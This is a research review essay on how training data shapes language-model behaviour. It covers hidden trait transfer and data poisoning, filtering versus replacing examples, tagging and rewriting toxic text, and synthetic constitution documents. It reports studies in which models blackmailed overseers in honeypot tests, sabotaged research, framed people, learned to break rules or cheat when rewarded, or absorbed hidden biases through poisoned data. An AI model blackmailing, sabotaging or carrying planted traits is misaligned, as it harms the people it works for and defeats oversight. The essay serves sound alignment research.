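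**The trait may pass through hidden traces.** In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated text. In Anthropic's example, a teacher that loved owls wrote only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls. The effect seems to depend mainly on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share one, and the teacher and student in Conmy's pairs came from different companies, so ordinary subliminal learning is unlikely to explain either set of results. A related effect is still possible. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a liking for the United Kingdom passed from Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1 through short answers to general questions, even after the researchers removed every reference to the country that they could detect.

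**The student infers a whole character.** This explanation applies the persona selection model to fine-tuning. The student learns what sort of assistant would have written all the answers, then behaves like that assistant in situations the answers don't cover. Deleting 734 answers about dates leaves 9,266 from the same assistant, so the student would arrive at much the same character. Replacing those 734 answers gives the student direct evidence that the assistant accepts the date. Engels and Nanda see the smooth mixture curve as mild support for this explanation, but they could not distinguish it from the simpler one that mild examples of the trait remain.

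The results weaken one version of this explanation, in which the student infers that it is Gemini and acts out what it learned about Gemini in pretraining. If a single Gemini identity produced all three traits, they should have responded to the same changes, but negative emotion responded to different changes from the other two. Conmy tested the idea more directly by deleting every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion, so any character it had inferred did not depend on the name.

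**The fine-tuning prompts may not cover the test situation.** The model would then fall back on habits from pretraining, and deleting more examples could not help. An unusual selection of prompts, such as a large number of trick questions, might also make a model behave oddly even if every answer is good. Neither idea explains the date confusion or blackmail, because both traits appeared or disappeared when the answers changed and the 10,000 prompts stayed the same. These ideas fit negative emotion better, since it fell when the prompts changed. Gemini's own prompts might not cover responding to criticism, or some of their answers might express frustration. Engels and Nanda did not test which explanation is right.

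**Earlier training has already fixed the habit in place.** Training Gemini on Olmo's answers removed date confusion and blackmail, so pretraining had not fixed them in place. But pretraining may be part of the cause of negative emotion, because the Gemini base model expressed considerably more of it than the Olmo base model after both were trained on the same Olmo data.

The best support for this last explanation comes from more ordinary habits. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied seven, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the midtrained version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on a sample of about 25,000 examples. For each habit, they used several methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, then deleted the top 10% or 25%.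 This generally reduced the habit no more than deleting the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" along with a word such as "feeling", yet deleting the top 10% did not make the model validate feelings less often.

Training on coding problems alone also produced several of the habits, such as presenting both sides and leaning towards liberal views. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo 3 had already learned a general assistant character in midtraining, which includes instruction-following text, and that almost any fine-tuning brings it out. In line with this, deletion worked somewhat better when they started from a version of the model that hadn't been midtrained.

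The exception was refusal of harmful requests, which deletion did reduce. Training on coding problems did not increase refusals, so the model probably learned to refuse from particular examples in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added the top-ranked examples to the coding data, refusals returned.

Replacing examples can also fail. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from their training text but kept the words, and the share of the trained model's answers with bold type did not fall.

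### Finding the documents that matter

Deletion works much better when the unwanted behaviour comes from a distinct source. To check their ranking methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations from another dataset. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to general questions 18.7% of the time. Deleting half of the data at random lowered the rate to 13.9%. When an AI judge chose which half to delete, its selection included 5,837 of the 6,000 financial examples, and the rate fell to zero. The harmless conversations alone did not produce the misalignment. In the Gemini experiment, by contrast, the answers left after deletion came from the same teacher as the deleted ones.

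A swap is most informative when the old and new documents differ only in the trait. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used the *Phantom Transfer* data to make swaps of this kind. In that data, a teacher model told to admire a person, country or religion had answered a set of ordinary prompts. Each answer had a clean twin, written for the same prompt without the instruction to admire. The researchers could drop a suspect document or replace it with its twin.

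Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, reports that swapping documents for clean ones generally reduced the trait more than dropping them did. Swapping random documents also helped, so part of the benefit came from adding clean text. But the choice of documents mattered a lot when only a few were swapped. The student originally named the admired subject in 63% of its test answers. Replacing a random 1% of the documents lowered this to 61%, while replacing the 1% chosen by the study's new method, SwapMagic, lowered it to 31%. An AI judge's choices lowered it only to 54%, which suggests that the most influential documents did not look especially suspicious.

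The test was easy for this kind of method. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, which favours hidden transfer, and every document had a matching replacement. According to Barlark, the researchers call the task unrealistically favourable, and their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. Clean text can also backfire. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that acquired a hidden trait only after clean examples were added to the bad ones.

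## Can a model behave better for having seen the bad text?

Deleting bad text can fail to remove a habit, and some researchers argue that it can also do harm. They reason that a model trained on no insults has a poor internal representation of insulting language, so it will struggle to recognise an insult in a user's message or to learn later to avoid writing one. On this view, a developer should keep the bad text, perhaps labelled or rewritten.

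The argument mixes the claim that bad text makes a model easier to correct afterwards, for example in post-training, with the claim that bad text improves the model even if nobody corrects it. Several experiments support the first claim, mostly for toxic language and harmful requests in models of one or two billion parameters. The second has much weaker support.

### An early comparison of deleting and tagging

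The idea of keeping bad text under a label is older than most of the research on AI assistants. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, on 3.32 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks a standard style guide. For each of these goals they compared ordinary training with filtering and four other methods. The best overall was tagging, which they call conditional training. For offensive language it works as follows:

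1. Software splits every document into sentences.
2. A classifier estimates how likely each sentence is to be toxic.
3. The software puts a "good" tag before each sentence that scores below a threshold and a "bad" tag before each of the others.
4. The model trains on the tagged text in the usual way, and so learns what kind of sentence follows each tag.
5. When the model writes, the researchers start it off with the good tag.

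*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, reports that the researchers also set the probability of both tags to zero while the model was writing, so that it could not switch itself to the bad kind of sentence.

Tagging lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering ranked first or second at reducing unwanted content on all three tasks. But for personal information and code, it reduced general ability more than any other method, judged by how far the model's predictions departed from those of the much larger GPT-3. That measure may exaggerate the loss. On a test of whether the models' code worked, the filtered model was the only one to match the ordinarily trained model when given a hundred attempts at each problem.

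Tagging also worked better when it began at the start of training than when it was added later. A model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013 for leaked personal information, while one trained with tags only in the second half scored 0.0018. An automated attacker needed ten rounds to push the model tagged from the start to a score that a model tagged late reached after one round.

The good tag is a form of correction, since the developer applies it every time the model writes. The results are therefore evidence about whether a developer can control a model that has learned from bad text, and they give little evidence of how it would behave without that control. The model can also still write the bad sentences, and anyone with a copy of it could try to elicit them by supplying the bad tag. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness of such methods in *Teaching Models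 to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*.

### Toxic text and later correction

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the argument about representation more directly. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space that these numbers define. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

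E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

Here v(i) is the unit vector in the direction of concept *i*. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it points the same way as another direction or exactly opposite to it. If toxicity overlaps heavily with informal speech, for example, a developer who pushes the model away from toxicity will also make it more formal.

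The researchers first trained a toy model with four dimensions on twelve patterns, some of them rare. With N patterns in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. But even the common patterns had an entanglement of about 0.8. The rare ones started higher and fell towards that level as the researchers added more examples of them.

They then trained billion-parameter language models on clean web text mixed with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%, and they trained two models on each mixture. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output.

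| Correction | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity: clean | Real Toxicity: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

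Steering means shifting the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. Without correction, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After every kind of correction, it was less toxic than the clean model. The study therefore suggests that bad text makes a model easier to correct, but makes its behavior worse without correction.

The size of the benefit depended on the method. Supervised fine-tuning gained only about two points from the toxic text, while preference pairs gained 11 and 17. Strong steering showed large gains, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, and more so if the model had trained on 4chan. Weak steering is a fairer comparison because it did little damage to either model, and the toxic text still gave an advantage of 20 points on Toxigen and 5 on the other set. Against attack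 strings optimised to make the model comply with harmful requests, the toxic text helped only in combination with steering. With steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 10% model and 46% against the clean one, compared with about 80% against both without it.

Too much toxic text reduced the benefit. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With preference pairs, the best share was 10% on one set of prompts and 15% on the other, and both scores were worse at 20%. Without either correction, toxicity rose throughout the range from zero to 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment and do not offer 10% as a general rule.

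The clean text in this experiment was C4, which its makers had already filtered. The result is therefore better evidence against removing all toxic text than for adding forum posts to an ordinary web corpus, which already contains some. It also concerns toxicity, which a classifier can often detect in a single sentence, while scheming or resistance to shutdown may be harder to represent as one direction. The closest evidence for those traits comes from Tice and colleagues, whose model trained on extra misaligned text was less misaligned after post-training than their unfiltered model. They cite Li and colleagues' work as a possible explanation.

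### Rewriting the harmful text

A developer can also keep the subject of a harmful document and change how the text treats it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite many of the unsafe ones. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers turned the most harmful documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then turned those into articles on moral questions. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in the original unsafe text.

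They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this material and gave all of them ordinary safety training, after which every model refused almost all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but can still weaken earlier safety training, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
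|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral articles | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tagged unsafe text | About 8% |

Only the top two rows compare keeping raw bad text with deleting it. The model trained on the raw text kept more of its safety training, which supports the claim about correction, but the gap is only 5 points. Keeping only the safest documents also removes much harmless or merely sensitive material, and a milder filter may do no damage. In the smaller trial of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which used a milder filter, the filtered model chose the answer that fitted a written set of values 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the model trained on unfiltered text and 25% for guessing.

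The larger improvements came from rewritten text, refusals and moral articles. These are good examples made from bad ones, so using them is closer to swapping or adding text than to leaving bad text in place. The results show that a developer can gain more by making good examples from a harmful document than by deleting it, but they don't show that the harmful wording was useful.

The tagged text preserves the original wording, and it brought a further large gain. The tag is useful partly because it makes possible a search method called SafeBeam, which drafts several continuations at once and, at each step, discards the half most likely to lead to the warning tag. Timing also mattered. When the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

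Before any safety training, the model trained on raw text completed 44% of harmful prompts, and the model with the full treatment completed 11%. Harmful text can therefore help produce a model that behaves better even without safety training, if the developer rewrites or tags the text first. But the treated model had also trained on thousands of explicit refusals, which would probably have helped on their own.

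### When the treatment should begin

Maini and colleagues applied their treatment from the start of training. Several of the same researchers later asked whether a model should begin with safe text alone. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten text, refusals and moral articles at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. In one set of runs, they also included the tagged unsafe text.

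With ordinary text generation, the base models that started the treatment at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% gave the best result. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was usually best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn which text the warning tag goes with. The exception was optimised attack strings, which models that started at 20% or 60% resisted better.

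The safe-only base model's poor performance does not establish that bad text improves even an uncorrected model, because the other three models had trained on refusals and explanations that the safe-only model never received. Sam and colleagues did not include a model trained on untreated harmful text, so their results cannot show whether the safe-only model did worse because it lacked bad examples or because it lacked good ones.

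An earlier start also means more treated text, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Quantity alone cannot explain the results, because with ordinary generation, starting in the middle worked best. Models treated early were no less capable. The model treated from the start averaged 37.2% on seven standard tests, compared with 36.1% for the safe-only model, and scored 12.7% on a trivia test, compared with 6.0%.

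Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell safe from harmful text using only the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked best on models treated from the start, especially with the warning tags, but those models were not the safest under ordinary generation. This weakens the argument from representation. A clear internal distinction between safe and harmful text seems to help most when a method such as steering or SafeBeam uses it.

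### Learning to recognise bad text without learning to write it

A model that trains on insults in the ordinary way learns both to recognise and to produce them. Wang and colleagues separated the two. They took a nearly finished Olmo model with a billion parameters and trained it on a final 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit threads that had failed a toxicity filter. In one version, they left the toxic sentences in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The model still had to predict the harmless sentences that followed, using the toxic ones as context.

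A classifier using this model's internal activity identified toxic comments better than one using the activity of a model trained normally on the same threads. The model also wrote significantly less toxic text. Training on only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition. The results held after instruction tuning, and the researchers ran each method three times. For toxicity, then, a model needs to see bad text to recognise it well but does not need to be trained to write it.

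A test of a 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* suggests the opposite. The researchers kept the assistant character's comments but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents around them. Most of the improvement in following the written values disappeared. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues ignored only the toxic sentences in a thread, leaving the rest for the model to learn from, whereas here the model learned only from the short comment on each harmful document. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can recognise toxic language without preferring any particular set of values.

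A model does not always need to see a subject in pretraining before a developer can shape its behaviour on that subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training text and report that they could still align the resulting models on medical questions. This counts against a general rule that deletion makes correction impossible, but it does not refute the results on toxicity, because medicine is a field of knowledge rather than a bad habit.

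### Labels that do not work

Relabelling works only if the model connects the label with the text, which it doesn't always do. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on machine-written documents that presented false facts as true. Some documents opened with a warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief in outlandish claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, even when it listed exactly which parts were false. The model easily recognised the documents as untrue when asked about them directly. Training the model instead on conversations that told it to pretend the facts were true did prevent the belief.

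These experiments suggest that opening a story about a rebellious machine with a sentence condemning the machine could have little effect, although they tested facts, and a warning might work differently for dispositions. Korbak and colleagues had put a tag before every sentence and used the good tag again whenever the model wrote. The false documents carried only one warning, at the top, and the later questions included no reminder of it. Commenting only on bad text may also be less effective. In the small trials of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, models were worse at following the written values and at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers when the comments appeared only on harmful documents than when they appeared on both harmful and harmless ones.

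## What should the added text contain?

The added text can show an AI system behaving well in situations like those it will be tested on, explain why that behaviour is right, describe a whole character, or tell stories. Anthropic tried all of these on its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers explaining a good choice worked far better than answers that only made one, and that text quite unlike the test could also help. Other groups' results agree with this only in part. Stories about good AI systems did little for a smaller model, and in another experiment the reasons given for a set of rules hardly mattered.

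### Good choices, reasons and advice

The work began with Lynch and colleagues' blackmail scenario. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that when Claude had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in its pretraining text. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

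The researchers compared remedies using three honeypots, staged scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across the three.

The researchers first wrote scenarios much like the honeypots and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude behaved properly. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%. Next, they gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote its answers and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction told Claude to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Claude made the right choice in both sets of transcripts, but it reasoned more about its ethical obligations in the new ones, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

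They then tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect at a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automatic defences that act without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot-like scenarios.

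| Added text | Tokens | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good choices in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 22% | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 22% | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with some stories | Over 300 million | Over 60% | 25% |

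The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it gives the rate of blackmail alone, for models that had received only light, generic fine-tuning.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Claude first drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's published description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less often than the original model.

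The advice also helped more in situations unlike the honeypots. The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, while training on honeypot-like scenarios brought no improvement. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on honeypot-like scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods.

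Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their experiments do not fully isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instruction and the rewriting probably changed both which values the answers expressed and how much they explained, and nobody trained a model on the rewritten advice with the explanations removed.

### Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI

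Because the advice had worked, the researchers tried teaching the constitution itself, using synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained a base model on the synthetic documents, then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The best documents either imitated web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might write about a country's constitution. When the researchers turned the same material into questions and answers, the models recalled the constitution less accurately.

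Some of the documents were fiction. In an early trial, a base model wrote 14 million tokens of stories about superintelligent AI systems that act in line with the constitution. None was specifically about blackmail or similar temptations, yet training on them substantially reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots. A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, described the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the stories needed this psychological content or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

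With a large corpus that emphasised stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The rate fell as more text was added, and was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tried. The smaller corpora were not random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may account for a little of the apparent effect of size.

The models had learned more than the constitution's wording, since those that remembered it better also blackmailed less. But their answers about what Claude believes differed from their answers about what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the character the documents described. Opus 4.5's answers differed in the same way.

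To see whether the benefit would last, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three had trained on the constitution documents and then on either generic conversations, conversations about avoiding harm, or conversations about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better aligned remained so on the honeypots, on questions about the constitution and on the broader assessment. None of the four had trained on advice or honeypot-like scenarios without the documents, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit of those alone would last.

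This reinforcement learning pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. But the effect of the added text faded when OpenAI rewarded success at mathematics and coding, and when Baines and colleagues rewarded decisions about ships. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

Since Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude models have never blackmailed in Anthropic's test. Anthropic changed much else in its training over the same period, so this result doesn't show which kind of text was responsible.

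### Stories that did not help

Tice and colleagues also added two collections of fiction to the midtraining of their filtered model, and both did far worse than the dense documents about high-stakes choices. One collection contained 881 million tokens of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other contained 346 million tokens of new stories about benevolent beings who follow principles from a constitution. By comparison, about 500 million tokens of the dense documents, added at the same stage, lowered the filtered model's misalignment rate from 31% to 2%.

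The new stories referred to the benevolent beings with a special symbol. When the researchers told the model it was one of these beings, it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. But filtering alone also reduced misaligned choices, so the stories may have contributed little to the improvement.

The group that generated these stories describes them in *Special Persona Training Hyperstition Progress Report 2*. The settings range from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression, and the beings appear as advisers, village elders or members of a household. Each story is about 10,000 words long and illustrates three principles. The group concluded that the stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for training, and that blunt statements that these beings are always good seemed to work better.

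There are several possible reasons why stories helped Claude and not this model.

**Density.** A long story spends many of its tokens on scenery, plot and other characters, and in these collections the AI or benevolent being was often not the main character. Anthropic's later stories focused on the AI's thoughts and decisions. Density alone is not enough, though, because the dense documents did not consistently help OpenAI's larger model in agent tasks.

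Added text may work better when it resembles the test. The dense documents matched the test questions, which gave them a large advantage over a rewritten novel, and OpenAI found that the documents' effect faded as the tests became less like them. Anthropic's result fits this pattern less well, because its stories did not describe the honeypots. But if Claude treats the blackmail scenario as the start of a drama, stories about how AI characters behave are closer to that test than they appear.

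**Model size.** Tice and colleagues suspect that a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to apply lessons from low-stakes fiction to high-stakes decisions. Baines and colleagues found that even 50 million tokens of documents did not change the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model.

But small models can benefit from text about values. For *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents (45 million tokens) based on Claude's constitution. Some were conversations giving advice about dilemmas, and others were stories about a well-behaved AI. Lowet and Kurzeja produced a second set in almost the same way from a handbook that covered careful work but contained no moral values. They then trained an adapter (a small number of extra parameters) on each set, leaving the model's original parameters unchanged.

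The constitution adapter made the main model, which had 4 billion parameters, better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers, although the training text contained no such attempts, while the handbook adapter made it worse. The constitution adapter also almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in agent scenarios based on those of Lynch and colleagues. Since the two sets of text had the same formats and similar lengths, the values in them must have caused the different results.

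The researchers got the best protection against long, manipulative conversations by subtracting the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests was 10 to 18 percentage points higher. The effects were also smaller and less consistent in three other model families. The researchers mixed advice with stories, so the advice may have produced most of the effect.

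Closeness to the test probably explains much of the gap between the dense documents and the fiction, and size looks like a weaker explanation. Later training may also matter, because Anthropic tested its models after fine-tuning them on conversations, whereas Tice and colleagues tested the effect of fiction on base models.

### From a written specification to later behaviour

Anthropic's constitution documents resemble a method called model spec midtraining, which researchers introduced in 2026. A model spec is a written description of how a developer wants a model to behave. In this method, the developer turns the spec into many documents and trains the base model on them before post-training. Anthropic's process shows how one short specification can produce a large and varied corpus:

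1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides each type into subtypes, several thousand in total. One is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress.
3. It drafts several documents for each subtype with the constitution in view. Some are critical of the constitution or neutral about it.
4. A fresh copy of Claude reviews each draft and rewrites it where needed.
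5. Claude scores the results, and the researchers discard documents that conflict with the constitution.

Baines and colleagues used a similar process for their charter and mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary text. They trained one ship-dispatch model on this mixture and a second on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both models then trained on the same example decisions, which fitted either following the charter or maximising profit. When the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter in 90% of cases and the second chose profit in 92%. The documents therefore determined which motive each model learned from the examples.

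This influence works only while the examples don't favour the opposite choice. Altering 2% of them to favour the charter cut the second model's choice of profit from 92% to 46%. The opposite change had similarly made the first model abandon the charter.

Documents can also teach a rule that later training never demonstrates, but less reliably. In another test, the example decisions illustrated five of the charter's seven rules. A model of roughly 100 billion parameters followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, compared with 19% if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a similar effect. The researchers removed from post-training every example that cited a particular article of their constitution. A model whose pretraining comments included the article still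 cited it about a fifth as often as usual, while a model without the comments never cited it.

### Rules, reasons and demonstrations

Showing a rule in action seems to help the model follow it. When Baines and colleagues replaced all documents that demonstrated the two untaught rules with the same amount of text describing models that follow those rules, the benefit of the documents shrank in both models. Demonstrations without reasons did little for Claude, but this result complicates Anthropic's conclusion, since general descriptions without demonstrations also have a weaker effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that a combination of teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour worked best.

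The evidence is mixed on whether the added text should give reasons for the rules it states. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that the original work on model spec midtraining compared a spec of bare rules with one that explained the values behind them. The explanations reduced "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its rules to justify breaking them.

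Khursheed and colleagues then ran their own comparison with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest and preferring certain cheeses. The first gave no reasons for the rules. The second said the model must obey them because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from a commitment to America's interests; for example, it said the model should avoid harm because the country's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. They trained one model for each constitution, first on documents about it, then on example answers, then by reinforcement learning.

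The models learned their reasons. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But all three scored similarly on tests of honesty and misalignment, and all three learned to break the rules when further training rewarded it. In the scenarios of Lynch and colleagues, the third model took harmful actions about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the other two did so somewhat more often.

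These results do not directly contradict Anthropic's. All three models had practised considering their constitution before answering, so even the model whose constitution gave rules without reasons had learned to reason about them. The third constitution also gave a poor reason for being honest or avoiding harm, since it made both depend on national advantage. Anthropic's examples worked through the considerations in each case, which probably teaches more than attaching one general justification to a rule.

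The narrator's point of view can also matter. In small trials for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, first-person comments made the model follow its constitution better, while third-person comments or plain summaries left it close to an untreated model. Anthropic, by contrast, told Claude to write its constitution documents from a third party's perspective, and they worked. The first-person comments followed the same marker that later introduced the assistant's answers, which may have helped the model connect that voice with its own role. Anthropic's documents made the connection by naming Claude.

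### Can text that rejects a bad act teach it?

Text about good behaviour often has to mention bad behaviour. For example, the dense documents of Tice and colleagues frequently describe an AI that considers deceiving someone and decides against it. Such text could do harm if a model learns the deception but not the decision against it.

Models tend to ignore statements that a text is untrue. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained models on documents that began and ended with a notice saying the content was fictional. The models later identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Researchers call this effect negation neglect. Penman raised the figure to about 91% by leaving out the notices and using a separate trained module to alter how the model's parameters changed in response to each document. Other signals about a text's reliability are similarly weak. In *Believe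 It or Not*, models learned false facts equally well whether the documents attributed them to real people and institutions, invented ones or none.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested whether a warning could stop a model from learning a bad practice. He fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on different texts about insecure code, mixed with ordinary code, and then gave it programming tasks.

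| Training text | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code marked "do not use" | 76.7% |
| Explanations of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions in stories and news | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

The warning made no statistically significant difference, but every answer the model gave after this training included it. The model had learned that this kind of warning comes with insecure code, and it reproduced both.

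This suggests that the order of events in a text matters more than the author's disapproval. In the marked code, a warning accompanies the bad act, but the text then shows the act in full. In a story about an AI that is tempted to lie but tells the truth, the temptation is followed by the good act. That would explain why the documents of Tice and colleagues made the model choose misaligned options less often, even though they mentioned so many of them. Anthropic also reports that putting an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved answers in the training data lowered misbehaviour further.

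Anthropic's instructions for writing documents follow a similar principle. An article may criticise the constitution, but anything Claude says or does in it must be consistent with the constitution, because a model could learn from an example of Claude misbehaving. The instructions are not meant to keep the model ignorant of bad options. In a sample of reasoning from the blackmail test, the model trained on advice lists blackmail first among its options, explains why it would be wrong and accepts being shut down.

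Even so, mentioning a bad act may carry some risk. In Enkhbayar's experiment, explanations of security flaws doubled the rate of insecure answers even though the explanations contained no code, but the experiment covered only one small model and a narrow skill. A direct test would train models on two versions of the same stories, one in which the AI considers the bad option and rejects it, and one in which the option never comes up.

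## How much added text is needed?

Researchers have changed models' behaviour by adding between a few million and several billion tokens to their training text. Three million tokens of advice were enough to change Claude's behaviour in Anthropic's honeypot tests, while Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens to get their main result. One way to compare these amounts is to assume that a model copies the proportions of good and bad behaviour in its training text. That assumption is too simple, but it gives precise predictions, and comparing them with real results shows what else matters.

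### The share model

Suppose a corpus contains *b* documents in which AI systems behave badly in a certain kind of situation and *g* in which they behave well. Suppose also that the model's chance of behaving badly equals the share of bad documents, b / (b + g). This is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that models work this way.

Deleting a fraction *r* of the bad documents leaves b(1 − r) of them. Adding *a* good documents leaves all the bad ones in place but raises the number of good ones to g + a. The two edits have the same effect when they produce the same ratio of good documents to bad:

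g / (b(1 − r)) = (g + a) / b

Solving for *a* gives:

a = g · r / (1 − r)

With 900 bad documents and 100 good ones, the results are:

| Edit | Bad documents | Good documents | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Delete 90% of the bad | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Add 900 good | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
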